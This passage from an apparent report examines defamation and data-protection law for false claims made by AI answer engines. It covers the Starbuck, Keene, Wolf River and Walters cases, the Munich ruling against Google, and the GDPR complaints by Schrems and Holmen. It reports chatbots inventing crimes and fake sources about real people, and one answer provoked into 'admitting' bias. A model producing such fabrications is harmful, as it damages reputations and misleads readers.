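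In September 2026, a federal judge in Illinois allowed part of the case to proceed. Google had argued that its overviews were starting points for research, not statements of fact, and that they carried a warning about mistakes. Google had not yet responded to the amended complaint when Bot Mutiny published its report in mid-October.

### Robby Starbuck and Google

Starbuck's dispute with Google began before his dispute with Meta. Adams (2026) summarized his allegations in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* and accepted them as true only to decide whether the case could continue.

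In December 2023, Starbuck learned that Google's chatbot Bard was falsely linking him to a white supremacist. On 13 December, he complained in a public post that tagged Google and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. A Google employee contacted him the same day, and the two then corresponded by email. He posted again on 22 February 2024. Two days later, the employee wrote that she had tried to help without success and had submitted her resignation.

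Google also replied to the Munich publishers on the day they complained. In both disputes, the quick reply did not lead to a quick correction, so the time to a first response is a poor measure of how well an operator handles complaints.

Google merged Bard into its Gemini product on 8 February 2024. The complaint gives few exact dates for the next year and a half, so it's unclear whether the claims from 2023 continued after the merger. Letters from Starbuck reached Google's legal department around 31 July and 12 August 2025. The lawsuit lists 22 false statements from 14 August to 17 October. Most accuse him of crimes or sexual misconduct, and he says all of them are invented. Google doesn't contend that any are true.

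The record doesn't show that Google ignored two warnings and let the same claims continue for 78 days, because neither side gave the judge the warning letters. If the letters didn't mention a particular accusation, the correction delay for it had not begun. The judge noted that the letters might have identified all 22 statements, which was enough for the case to proceed but isn't evidence that they did.

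According to the complaint, Google's AI repeatedly linked Starbuck to the Capitol riot, on 15, 20, 21 and 27 August. His dispute with Meta centered on the same claim, and by then news reports about that dispute had mentioned him alongside the riot many times. Google's model may have taken reports of a false accusation and stated the accusation as fact. That would be a synthesis error, and more news coverage of his denials could make it worse.

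Many of the other accusations change from one answer to the next. On 17 October, the last date on the list, Google's AI allegedly generated a statement that Starbuck had shot a man in the leg and pleaded guilty to a lesser charge. No earlier statement on the list mentions a shooting, so a filter built from the first 21 could easily have missed the last one. Starbuck also alleges that the AI's sources were made up. The ruling doesn't settle the cause, but the changing accusations and made-up sources suggest that the model was guessing. If so, training it to decline unsupported accusations about people would probably work better than blocking each one.

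The timing of the statements is hard to interpret. Of the 22, 17 date from 14 to 27 August. Google may have improved its systems after that, or Starbuck may have asked fewer questions. The ruling's list gives the date and content of each answer but not the question that produced it. It also uses "Google AI" for several products, so a statement from October may have come from a different product than a similar one from August.

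Google disputes some of Starbuck's most striking evidence. He says the AI generated an admission of deliberate bias against him, but Google told the court that manipulative inputs had produced it. He also cites the AI's output for his claim that it gave false statements about him to 2,843,917 people. Google replied that he can't accuse the AI of constant falsehoods and then rely on it for that number. The judge accepted the number as possible for now, but it's very weak evidence of how many people saw the claims, because a chatbot can easily make up a precise figure.

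Google also argued that Starbuck should have explained how the company could have fixed the problem, but the judge found no rule requiring this. A complainant would struggle to give such an explanation, since outsiders rarely know what caused the error.

### Why court cases are a poor guide to the usual delay

Lawsuits can make corrections look slower than they usually are, because people whose complaint succeeds in a few days have little reason to hire a lawyer. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 people and firms report false claims. The operator fixes 950 of them within a week, the other 50 are still appearing six months later, and five of those 50 complainants sue. Anyone who studied only the lawsuits would conclude that a correction takes more than six months, even though the typical complainant waited less than a week.

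PPC Land counted at least six AI defamation lawsuits in the United States over the two years to November 2025. Even if only a small share of AI answers contain a false claim about someone, very few of those claims lead to a lawsuit. The people who sue are also unusual, because they noticed the claim, saved evidence and could find a lawyer, and some could document large losses.

Quick fixes rarely leave a public record unless journalists report on them. OpenAI's fix for the name David Mayer and Google's removal of the liver-test overviews both followed press coverage. But neither case involved a false accusation against a person or company, so they don't show how quickly a firm like Tarn Hill could expect a correction.

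Full Fact's test is a better comparison because it didn't depend on anyone suing. Most of the errors it listed occurred before Full Fact published its fact checks, so many false answers seem to improve without any legal complaint. But little-known firms rarely have a published fact check to help them.

Some complaints fail because the answer wasn't false. In September 2025, a court in Frankfurt rejected plastic surgeons' request for an injunction against an AI Overview about medical procedures because it found the overview accurate when read in full. Such cases aren't slow corrections, but a list of unresolved complaints would include them alongside real errors.

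Court cases also miss some of the longest-lasting claims. A small firm may lose customers for years without learning that an answer engine is showing them a false claim, and so never complain. Even Wolf River, which knew about the claim, made no documented complaint for the first 193 days.

The kinds of error in these cases may also be unrepresentative. All four disputes seem to involve synthesis errors, at least in part. Synthesis errors are likely to be more common in court than in ordinary complaints, because people can sometimes resolve a source error with the page's owner instead of suing the operator.

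The dates need similar caution because complainants tend to collect evidence when they are preparing to file. Many of Wolf River's screenshots come from 5 to 12 March 2025, and it signed its complaint on 12 March. Keene's last two examples come from late September 2026, about two weeks before he filed the amended complaint. Gaps between the examples may only mean that nobody was searching.

Complainants also have no reason to save answers without the false claim. The false answer about Wolf River on 11 November 2025 could have come from the only search that day or from one search in fifty. Google might have removed the claim the next morning, or the claim might have kept appearing for months. The last recorded appearance shows only that the claim had not permanently disappeared by that date.

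Google's records could answer many of these questions. They might show when a complaint reached someone who could act on it, what that person changed and how often the claim appeared before and after. Starbuck's case can now proceed to discovery, when each side can demand documents from the other. A settlement could keep those records private, and Nina Brown, a professor of media law at Syracuse University quoted by PPC Land, expects AI companies to settle the cases they are most likely to lose.

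## What does a complaint change in a defamation case?

Under American defamation law, liability usually depends on what a company knew, or should have known, when it published a false statement. Before anyone complains, an answer engine's operator can argue that nobody on its staff had seen the statement. A specific complaint makes that argument much weaker if a later answer repeats the claim. In German courts, the company's knowledge matters less if the complainant only wants the statement stopped.

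### What a plaintiff has to prove

Defamation is a false statement that damages someone's reputation. In Delaware it has five elements, according to Adams, the judge in Robby Starbuck's case against Google. The statement must be defamatory and refer to the plaintiff, a third party must receive it and understand its damaging meaning, and the plaintiff must suffer injury.

The second element, publication, requires that at least one person other than the subject saw the claim. If Tarn Hill Solar's owner were the only person who ever saw the lawsuit claim, there would be no case, even if the owner had saved screenshots. Either the homeowner who read it or the customer who canceled an order is enough to meet the requirement.

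The plaintiff must also show fault, and the degree required depends on who the plaintiff is. A private person or firm usually has to show negligence, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care to determine whether the statement was true. States can set their own rule for private plaintiffs, but since *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) they have had to require some fault.

A public figure has to prove actual malice, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term doesn't refer to spite. The Supreme Court has explained recklessness as having serious doubts about the truth. The plaintiff needs clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. The Court left the rule in place in mid-2026 when it declined to hear the lawyer Alan Dershowitz's case against CNN, as Masnick reported on Techdirt.

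Tarn Hill would probably count as a private figure and, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, so would Wolf River Electric, the Minnesota solar installer. Google and Starbuck agree, at least for now, that Starbuck is a public figure, so he must prove actual malice. The judge in James Keene's case treats Keene as a limited public figure, someone who is a public figure only on a particular subject, and he must also prove actual malice.

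### Why repeating the claim after a complaint counts for so much

Suppose Tarn Hill's owner writes to the operator on 22 March. She or he quotes the false sentence, gives the question that produced it, and encloses the court notice showing that the attorney general sued Tarn Hill Home Finance. On 10 April, an answer repeats the claim.

A negligence claim over the answers before 22 March would have to challenge the engine's general design. Experts would argue about how often it makes mistakes and whether a careful company would have released it. The dispute over the 10 April answer is much narrower. By then the operator had had the court notice for 19 days, and a jury can ask what the operator did with the notice.

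The complaint matters even more when the plaintiff is a public figure. Every operator knows that its system makes mistakes, but that is different from knowing that a particular sentence is false. Nobody at the company read the sentence before the homeowner did, so nobody there had a belief about whether it was true. Unless the plaintiff can show that the company designed the system to produce false statements, a specific complaint may be the only way to prove that anyone there knew the sentence was false.

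A complaint also creates more legal risk for an answer engine than for a newspaper. A newspaper prints a story once, and a letter that arrives afterward is weak evidence of what the editors believed when they printed it. An answer engine writes the claim again for each reader, so the answer on 10 April is more like a second edition printed after the letter arrived. Adams notes that courts have sometimes inferred malice even from a refusal to retract, which happens after publication. Here, the company would have known about the complaint before its engine repeated the claim.

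A complaint doesn't prove that the answer is false, though. In *Harte-Hanks v. Connaughton* (1989), the Supreme Court accepted that people accused of wrongdoing deny it so often that a denial alone need not alert a reporter to an error. The court notice would therefore help Tarn Hill much more than a message saying only "This is a lie." A complaint also alerts the company only to the claim it identifies. If Keene told Google only about the invented life sentence, his letters are poor evidence that Google knew he had never sold guns.

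A complaint also can't prove fault for harm that came before it. All the lost sales that Wolf River itemized came before its first recorded notice to Google, so for those sales it will have to show that Google was negligent even without a warning. Repeating the false claim after the notice could still affect the size of the award. Under *Gertz*, when a statement involves a matter of public concern, a private plaintiff who proves only negligence can recover for actual injury, but not presumed or punitive damages. Wolf River's letter to Google claimed presumed damages "without requiring proof of specific financial harm." If the courts consider a supposed state lawsuit a matter of public concern, Wolf River would need to prove actual malice to recover those damages, and the answers after March 2025 would be its best evidence.

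### Whose knowledge counts?

A company can know something only through its people. Delaware courts require a plaintiff to prove that the people responsible for the publication had the required state of mind. At a newspaper, those people are the reporter and the editor. At an answer engine, nobody chose the false sentence, and the people who learn that it's false may have no power over the system.

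Tarn Hill's letter might reach a lawyer, who forwards it to a support team, which asks an engineer to add a filter. To prove malice, the owner would have to show that someone in this chain understood the claim was false, was responsible for the engine's answers, and let the engine keep repeating it. If nobody read the letter, the owner could not use it to show that anyone knew the claim was false.

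This could reward a company for keeping complaints away from anyone who can act on them. The Supreme Court has partly addressed this problem by treating deliberate avoidance of the truth as a form of recklessness. But understaffing a complaints desk is more likely to look negligent than reckless, which helps Tarn Hill more than it helps Starbuck.

Starbuck's letters reached Google's legal department in the summer of 2025. Adams found no binding rule requiring him to write directly to the responsible staff. She also declined to assume that the lawyers weren't among those staff, because running such a system is a team effort. At trial, Starbuck will still have to prove what particular people knew.

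His earlier complaints show how hard that could be. The Google employee who emailed with him in 2023 clearly knew about the problem, but her knowledge may not count if she had no responsibility for what the chatbot Bard published. Those complaints were also about other statements. Adams kept the complaints in the case because Google later merged Bard into Gemini, so the two might share a fault, but she did not decide how much the complaints prove.

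### How far the American cases have gone

| Plaintiff and defendant | Fault the plaintiff must prove | Latest recorded step | What the court has decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark Walters v. OpenAI | Actual malice, but the court found no negligence either | Judgment for OpenAI, May 2025 | A general tendency to make mistakes does not prove fault |
| Robby Starbuck v. Google | Actual malice | Judge refused to dismiss, July 2026 | Ignored complaints could support a finding of malice |
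| James Keene v. Google | Actual malice | Keene filed an amended complaint, October 2026 | Part of the case can proceed, and whether a disclaimer appeared is a disputed fact (September 2026) |
| Wolf River Electric v. Google | Probably negligence | Returned to state court, January 2026 | Nothing yet about fault |

Only the Walters case has produced a judgment on the evidence. Mark Walters hosts a nationally syndicated radio show about gun rights. In 2023, the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, an advocacy group. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2024), ChatGPT replied that the suit accused Walters of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. Lambert points out in *Defamation in the AI Age* that Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit and that nobody had accused him of either offense.

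The judge refused to dismiss the case in January 2024. Sixteen months later, after both sides had gathered evidence, she granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when no important fact is in dispute.

The decision depended largely on who read the summary. The judge held that a reasonable person in Riehl's position would not have taken it as fact, according to Covington's *Georgia Court Dismisses Defamation Suit Against AI Developer OpenAI* (2025). OpenAI had warned users about inaccurate answers, and Riehl admitted that he hadn't believed this one, as Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) explains. This is a narrow basis for a general rule, because Riehl was a journalist summarizing a court document that he could check, whereas the homeowner has only the overview and perhaps a list of links.

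Walters also failed to prove fault. He argued that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could make things up. The court found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false. Gibson Dunn, which represented OpenAI, says the company wasn't even negligent, because it leads the industry in reducing such errors and takes care to warn users about them.

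In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, the law professor Eric Goldman welcomes the result but worries about some of the reasoning. If negligence depends on industry standards, every case could involve an expensive argument about what the industry and its standards are. He also reads the ruling as implying that taking steps against made-up answers always rules out actual malice. That rule would be too generous to an operator that had received a specific complaint, such as Tarn Hill's letter, because better training across millions of answers does little to explain why nobody acted on it.

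Walters's argument was about ChatGPT's errors in general, so the judgment doesn't establish what would have happened if he had warned OpenAI and ChatGPT had then repeated the claim. Georgia's supreme court held in *Mathis v. Cannon* (2002) that a libel plaintiff who doesn't ask for a retraction before suing can't recover punitive damages.

Starbuck alleges that the AI gave new false answers after he complained. Google argued that he had to reveal exactly what his complaint letters said. Adams disagreed because, at this stage, it was enough that the letters could have identified all 22 statements and reached the people who police the AI's answers, and that those people could have failed to correct the statements "even while they could do so."

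Adams found no rule requiring Starbuck to explain at the outset how Google could have fixed the problem, but her scenario assumes that Google could have done something, and that assumption may become important. Google might be able to show that it had no reliable way to remove the claims from a model's weights, but it would have a harder time showing that it couldn't have hidden answers about one person while it investigated.

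The ruling is weak evidence that Starbuck will win. At this stage, a plaintiff in Delaware only has to show that success is possible, which is easier than showing that it is plausible, as federal courts require. Walters got past the same stage and then lost. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Adams also left the new questions about AI undecided.

One theory of malice rests on the AI's alleged admission that it was deliberately biased against Starbuck. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) calls this theory "sensational", as did Adams, who nevertheless wouldn't reject it before seeing any evidence. Starbuck's letters are much better evidence of malice than the alleged admission, because language models readily produce plausible accounts of their own design, and Starbuck himself accuses this one of constantly making things up.

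Adams also mentioned his allegation that the AI made up its sources. Courts can treat invented sources as a sign of malice, but the comparison with human writers is weak. A reporter who invents a source knows that it doesn't exist, while a model can generate a false citation without anyone at the company intending or noticing it.

Keene's amended complaint relies even more heavily on notice. Google's alleged private apology could help Keene because it suggests that someone at Google accepted that the statements were false, which is close to the knowledge Keene has to prove. It could also help Google because it suggests that the company was not indifferent. The important evidence will be what happened after the apology and whether the person who sent it could change anything.

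Even if the plaintiff wins completely, the AI's answers might not be corrected, because the remedies that Bot Mutiny lists are all financial. The complaint's first page gives a minimum of $2.5 million, and what appears to be $250 million is given later.

Wolf River has the strongest facts. It is probably a private plaintiff, it lists canceled contracts, and it alleges that one customer ended a $150,000 contract even after the chief executive explained that Google was wrong. So far, the recorded rulings have decided only which court should hear the case. Google moved it to federal court on 9 June 2025, but the judge found that the 30-day deadline for doing so had started with Wolf River's letter in March and sent the case back to state court.

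### The companies' defenses

In January 2026, Google told a federal judge in Illinois that ordinary users would not believe that AI Overviews convey facts, because the overviews come with disclaimers, according to the legal news service Mealey's (2026).

The American judges in the Google cases have neither accepted nor rejected this argument. Adams had no record of which disclaimer appeared, how prominent it was, or who saw it. In Keene's case, the judge treated whether a disclaimer appeared as a disputed fact.

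A warning that AI can make mistakes should help the operator's defense somewhat, particularly when the reader can check the answer. But it doesn't identify which sentence is wrong, and Wolf River's customer apparently believed the overview over the company's own chief executive. The defense also gets weaker after a complaint, because the operator then knows about a specific false sentence and still gives readers only a general warning.

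Google's other main argument is that Starbuck provoked the errors. Brittain (2025) reported for Reuters that Google accused Starbuck of deliberately misusing its tools to make them "hallucinate" and said he had not named "a single person who was actually misled." His lawyer called this victim blaming.

The questions that led to a false answer affect what it proves. If someone asks a chatbot twenty times to list a person's crimes and it finally invents one, this proves that the system can make the claim but not that the public is seeing it. An answer to "is Tarn Hill Solar in trouble?" is much better evidence, especially if a customer typed the question. A complainant should therefore save the full conversation as well as the false sentence. Even a provoked answer can serve as notice, because the operator then knows that the system can produce this claim about this person.

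According to Lambert, OpenAI argued in the Walters case that showing an answer to one user was not publication. The judge ruled on other grounds. OpenAI's argument seems weak, because the user is a third party, and under traditional defamation law publication to a single third party is enough.

Operators can also say that they can't prevent every repetition, which is a good answer to a charge of actual malice if they have really tried. Suppose Google hid overviews for searches naming Tarn Hill within a day, but the claim then appeared in reply to a question about "local solar firms being sued." That would mean the fix was incomplete, not that Google recklessly disregarded the truth. If Google did nothing for three weeks, the difficulty of blocking every repetition would not excuse its failure to try.

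### Does Section 230 protect a generated answer?

Section 230 is the US law that protects websites from liability for what other people post. Under it, an online service isn't treated as the publisher or speaker of information "provided by another information content provider." Google therefore isn't liable for listing the false blog post about Tarn Hill among its ordinary search results, and Tarn Hill would have to sue the blogger.

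Section 230 defines a content provider as anyone responsible, even in part, for creating or developing information. An answer engine writes its own sentences, so its operator appears to fit that definition. Volokh and Bambauer conclude in *Can AI Libel You?* that Section 230 doesn't protect AI-generated content. Google didn't claim immunity when it sought to dismiss Starbuck's case, and instead made arguments about damages, publication and malice.

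The best argument for immunity is that an answer engine is only a neutral tool for processing other people's material. Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) cites *Goddard v. Google*, a 2009 case in which a federal court in California held that Google's keyword suggestions for advertisers did not make it a co-author of their ads. Wolf River's situation is different because the advertisers in *Goddard* decided what their ads said, while nobody outside Google decided that an overview should connect Wolf River to the attorney general's lawsuit.

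The origin of the error could therefore affect who is liable. Google's case for immunity is very weak for a synthesis error, which has no outside author. Its case is much stronger if an overview quotes the blogger's sentence word for word and names the blog. A paraphrase falls somewhere in between, and the Starbuck ruling gives no guidance on it.

### The Munich ruling

In the Munich publishers' case, Google claimed two European protections for companies that handle other people's content. It argued that it was a host under the EU's Digital Services Act, or at least a search engine that had to act only after notice of an obvious violation. The court rejected both arguments on 28 May 2026.

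The judges treated the overview as Google's own statement. According to PPC Land's account of the ruling, the overview combined material from several pages under headings that none of them used, and presented a complete answer. Google alone controlled the algorithms that did this. *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (Moody, 2026) quotes a summary of the ruling in which the court calls Google a direct infringer, meaning that it committed the violation itself rather than helping someone else commit it.

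German courts have usually been lenient with search engines because people need them to find things online. The Munich judges found that this reasoning doesn't extend to AI overviews, since users can still find things through the ordinary search results.

The court's most persuasive argument concerns synthesis errors, where an overview makes a false claim that no web page contains. There is then no page owner to sue, so if Google had to act only against obvious violations, a company harmed by a subtle falsehood would have no remedy against anyone. The argument is weaker when an overview accurately repeats a false page, because the page's owner is then responsible too.

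The publishers' complaints still gave the court a second reason to rule against Google. The court noted that even if Google were entitled to notice, it had received two complaints and was still showing similar claims on 10 February. Complaints matter more in Starbuck's case, where they are close to essential.

Google's disclaimer didn't protect it either. Under German media law, a correction in the article inside doesn't excuse a false headline, because some people read only the front page. The judges applied the same idea to overviews, whose readers have little reason to check every claim against the links.

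Treating every overview as Google's own words could lead Google to show fewer summaries about companies' business practices, and some of the lost summaries would have warned people about real scams. The ordinary results would still contain the warnings, but fewer readers would see them.

Two earlier German cases support the same conclusion. In September 2025, the Frankfurt court that rejected the plastic surgeons' request accepted that Google could in principle be liable for an objectively wrong overview. That month, a Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from claiming that the campaign group Campact received taxpayer funding. Grok had posted the claim from its own X account, so the words were easier to attribute to xAI than a summary of other people's pages would be.

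The Munich ruling is only a preliminary injunction from a regional court. Google is challenging it, according to MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of False AI-Generated Claims* (2026), so a higher court could narrow or overturn it.

### Can an answer engine obey an order never to repeat a claim?

The Munich order bans several accusations, including that the publishers lure customers into subscription traps, bill them after phone calls that never happened, and keep changing their names to avoid identification. The court can impose fines of up to €250,000 for each violation and order the detention of Google's executives for up to six months. Google objected that the requests were too vague, but a ban on exact sentences would be nearly useless because overviews are rarely worded the same way twice. German courts generally extend such orders to statements with essentially the same meaning.

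For a newspaper, compliance is simple, because an editor can decide not to print the accusation again. An answer engine may still have a small chance of producing it each time somebody searches. If each answer has a chance p of repeating the claim, and N people see independent answers, the chance of at least one repetition is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

Suppose Google reduces the rate to 1 in 1,000, and 500 people a month see an overview about one of the publishers. The chance of at least one violation is about 39% in the first month and more than 99% over a year. Google should expect about six violations in that year, with maximum fines totaling €1.5 million.

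To keep the chance of any violation in the year below 5%, Google could repeat the claim in no more than about 1 in 117,000 answers. Confirming that rate by testing would take about 350,000 independent answers, none of which repeated the claim. If the rate were 1 in 1,000, the publishers would need only 3,000 searches for a 95% chance of finding at least one violation.

Correcting pages or retraining the model is unlikely to give Google that much certainty. It could get much closer by showing no overview for any search that includes a publisher's name, which would have covered all three searches in the court record. It would also have to check draft overviews for the names, since someone could ask which publishers run subscription traps without naming one. These blocks would also hide accurate information about the publishers, so a strict order encourages Google to say nothing about them.

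However, German courts impose such fines only when a company is at fault for the violation. Google might not be fined if the claim reappeared once despite careful blocking and regular testing. A repetition would be hard to excuse if Google had only adjusted the reported searches, or had taken another three weeks to respond to a new complaint. The order doesn't set an acceptable error rate, so Google would learn whether its precautions were good enough only after someone documented a repetition and asked the court to fine it.

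## Does data-protection law set a deadline for correction?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a company to reply within one month when a person asks it to correct false personal data, or within three months if the request is complicated. The reply can be a refusal, and the law sets no fixed number of days for the correction itself. Two complaints about false statements from ChatGPT were still awaiting a decision in late 2026.

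The GDPR wouldn't help Tarn Hill Solar, because it protects living people, not companies. It covers "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person", which would include a false claim about the firm's owner by name but generally not a claim about the firm alone. A company has to rely on other laws, as the Munich publishers did.

### What the regulation requires

Suppose Tarn Hill's owner lives in Ireland and a chatbot names them as a defendant in the invented lawsuit. Four articles of the GDPR matter most.

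| Article | What the company has to do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5(1)(d) | Take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate personal data | "Without delay" |
| 16 | Correct inaccurate data when the person concerned asks | "Without undue delay" |
| 12(3) | Tell the person what it has done about the request | One month, with a possible extension of two more |
| 19 | Pass the correction on to anyone who received the data, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort | None given |

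If the owner sends a request on 22 March, the company has until 22 April to reply. It can extend the deadline to 22 June, 92 days after the request, if the case is complex or the requests are numerous, but it has to explain the extension by 22 April. The 25-day correction in the earlier example would meet the April deadline.

A company that refuses to make a correction has the same month to give its reasons and mention the right to complain to a regulator, so it can meet the deadline while the false claim stays up. The correction itself must be made "without undue delay", and what that means depends on the circumstances. Fixing a birth date in a customer database takes minutes, so a month would be hard to excuse. If the false claim is in a model's weights, the company could argue that it is reasonable to wait for the next version.

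Article 5 applies even before anyone complains, an advantage over American defamation law, where a plaintiff often needs an ignored complaint to prove fault. But Irish law balances the right to correction against freedom of expression and information, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The right to rectification*. The United Kingdom's version of the law, the *United Kingdom General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), keeps the wording of Article 16.

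### A wrong birth date

The first of the two complaints was that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for an unnamed public figure. Max Schrems, the Austrian privacy campaigner who founded the group noyb, confirmed to Fortune (2024) that he was the complainant.

noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024) gives the group's account of what happened when he asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. OpenAI refused, replying that correction wasn't possible. It said it could block answers to prompts that contained his name, but only by hiding everything else about him as well. noyb also says OpenAI didn't disclose what data it held about him or where the data came from, which the GDPR entitles people to know.

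OpenAI had a point about the model, since changing one fact in the weights without side effects is still difficult. But besides leaving the wrong date or blocking everything about Schrems, it could have had ChatGPT decline to give his birth date and still answer other questions about him. noyb objects that ChatGPT kept supplying a date instead of telling users it didn't have one.

In April 2023, Italy's data-protection regulator, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to let people correct false data that ChatGPT generated about them, or have it erased if correction was technically unfeasible. OpenAI then gave people a way to have information they considered inaccurate erased, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT*. The order applied to Italy, but it makes OpenAI's refusal a year later to erase Schrems's birth date harder to defend.

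noyb filed the complaint with the Austrian regulator on 29 April 2024. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, a log of the case, shows how slowly it moved. The regulator attempted a settlement in May. OpenAI sent Schrems a reply about his data in June, which noyb considered incomplete. In September, the Austrian regulator concluded that the case wasn't its alone to decide. The Irish regulator passed the complaint to a complaint-handling unit on 20 January 2025, 266 days after noyb had filed it. In late October 2026, noyb's *Artificial Intelligence*, a list of its cases, still showed the complaint as pending after almost two and a half years.

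### A false murder conviction

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a private citizen from Trondheim, Norway, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, tried to kill a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. Nobody has ever accused him of a crime, according to the complaint that noyb (2025) filed for him with the Norwegian regulator on 20 March 2025.

The answer mixed the invented crime with true details. Holmen has three sons and comes from Trondheim, and the age gap between the two boys in the story was close to the real one. These details made him easy to identify and could have made the rest more believable. The Decoder reports that it's unclear where ChatGPT got them.

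Holmen complained to OpenAI and received what noyb calls a template answer. After noyb filed the complaint, OpenAI said the case involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since updated its models, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. OpenAI also said it was still reviewing his case and looking for ways to make its models more accurate.

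By then ChatGPT could search the web, and noyb accepted in the complaint that this might make the murder story less likely to return. But web search can change an answer without changing the model's weights. The Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces lawsuit over false murder claim* (2025) reports noyb's argument that the false data might still be inside the system. If so, the model could repeat the story whenever it answered without searching. The original conversation was also still available through its permanent link.

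Searching brings a new risk for Holmen. There was presumably little about him online before the complaint, but many news reports now contain both his name and the word "murder". Most explain that the story is false, so they will probably help, but a model could still state the accusation as fact, as may have happened to Robby Starbuck.

noyb asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the false answer and "fine-tune" the model so that it gives accurate results about Holmen. It also asked for a temporary limit on OpenAI's use of his data during the investigation, and suggested a fine. The Irish regulator had taken the lead by 30 June 2025, the date of the last entry in the log kept by noyb. The case was still pending in late November 2026, 20 months after it began.

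### Is an invented claim personal data?

A company might object that the murder story isn't data about Holmen, because ChatGPT made it up. Jansen points out in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that this question comes before any duty to correct, and says the answer depends on whether the statement appears factual or fictional.

That test seems sensible. If Holmen had asked for a crime novel with himself as the villain, no reader would take the murders as information about him. But he asked a factual question, and the answer included his real hometown. Exempting invented statements would also be strange, because a company would have to correct a false claim that its engine copied from a blog but not a worse one that its model generated without a source.

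### Do the weights contain personal data?

The harder dispute is whether the model's weights contain personal data. If they do, the duty to correct may apply to the weights. Otherwise, the company only has to correct the model's inputs and outputs.

Hamburg's data-protection authority (HmbBfDI) took the second position in July 2024, in *Large Language Models and Personal Data*. The paper uses the example of a woman named Mia Müller. A model splits her name into fragments such as "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and its weights store how such fragments relate to one another. "Mü" is often followed by "ller", but that is a pattern in the German language, not a record about her.

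The authority argues that neither a word fragment nor its links to other fragments single out a person, unlike the data that the EU's top court has treated as personal. A vehicle identification number, for instance, is only a string of characters, but its purpose is to single out one car and, through it, the owner.

Researchers have extracted personal details from trained models. This appears to be strong evidence against Hamburg's view, but the authority argues that only lawful methods that don't take disproportionate effort count under the law. Extraction usually takes expertise, time and access to the training data, which is needed to tell a memorized fact from a correct guess.

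The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, reached a different conclusion five months later. EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) accepts that weights are mathematical objects but finds that personal data may still be "absorbed" in them. Encoding a fact doesn't stop it from being about someone if a person can get it back out. The board would treat a model as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely:

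- someone extracting personal data about the people in the training set
- someone obtaining such data through ordinary questions, even by accident

Regulators have to assess separately whether each model is anonymous. The board adds that a model can't be anonymous if its developer designed it to supply personal data from its training when someone asks about a particular person.

The Hamburg argument is weakest on ordinary questions. Holmen typed one short question and got back his hometown and the number of his sons, without attacking the model or needing its training data. If those details came from training, the model would seem to fail the board's second condition. Several details are unlikely to have matched by coincidence. Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI (2025), also warned in July that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word.

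The authority also argues that adjusting particular weights always risks damaging the whole model. The knowledge-editing results support that warning for a long series of edits, but less so for a correction to a single fact.

### What each view would require

In Hamburg's view, the rights to correction and erasure cover a chatbot's input and output, and the accuracy principle doesn't apply to the model on its own. OpenAI could comply quickly by filtering the murder story or giving the model a correct note about Holmen. But every product built on the model would need its own fix, and each product's operator would be responsible for making it. A company that only stored a copy of the model on its server would have no duties under the GDPR.

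Under the board's view, Holmen could ask OpenAI to edit or retrain the model if his data is in the weights, because a filter would leave the inaccurate data in place. noyb has requested fine-tuning, which is roughly the same remedy. People who downloaded an open model might also have to correct their own copies, which would be almost impossible to enforce.

But the board didn't go that far. The Irish regulator had asked it about anonymity, the legal grounds for training, and the consequences of training on unlawfully obtained data, but not whether a company has to correct individual facts in the weights. Article 5 also requires only reasonable steps, so if editing one fact would damage others, a regulator could accept a reliable block on the false claim now and a better model later.

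The dispute may matter less for an invented claim like the one about Holmen. The training data probably never contained a report of the murders, so the weights may hold no false record to correct, only a tendency to produce wrong guesses. A duty to correct the output would apply on either view, as would a duty to correct retrieved pages and cached answers. These are ordinary stored text, and an operator can't plausibly claim that a cached paragraph naming Holmen is just a language pattern.

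### Why the cases went to Ireland

When a company's use of data affects people in several EU countries, the regulator in the country where it has its main European base takes the lead, an arrangement officials call the one-stop shop. The Irish regulator recognized OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's main European base on 15 February 2024.

noyb objects that the Dublin office is mostly for show. It found only 22 employees on LinkedIn, most of them in sales or customer support, and argues that the people who control the model work in the United States. On that view, Norway could have decided Holmen's case itself. The case went to Ireland anyway.

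The same rule ended the best-known European case against ChatGPT. Italy's regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024, or 1.58% of its 2023 worldwide turnover (Chiara, 2025, *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance*). The fine covered issues such as privacy notices, age checks and a data breach, but not accuracy. The regulator considered the accuracy violation ongoing when Ireland took over, so it sent the file there.

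On 18 March 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the decision. The Italian regulator had argued that it could still punish violations that were complete before February 2024. The court found no legal basis for separating these from continuing ones. Since Italy hadn't reached a final decision by the time Ireland became the lead regulator, the whole case should have moved there.

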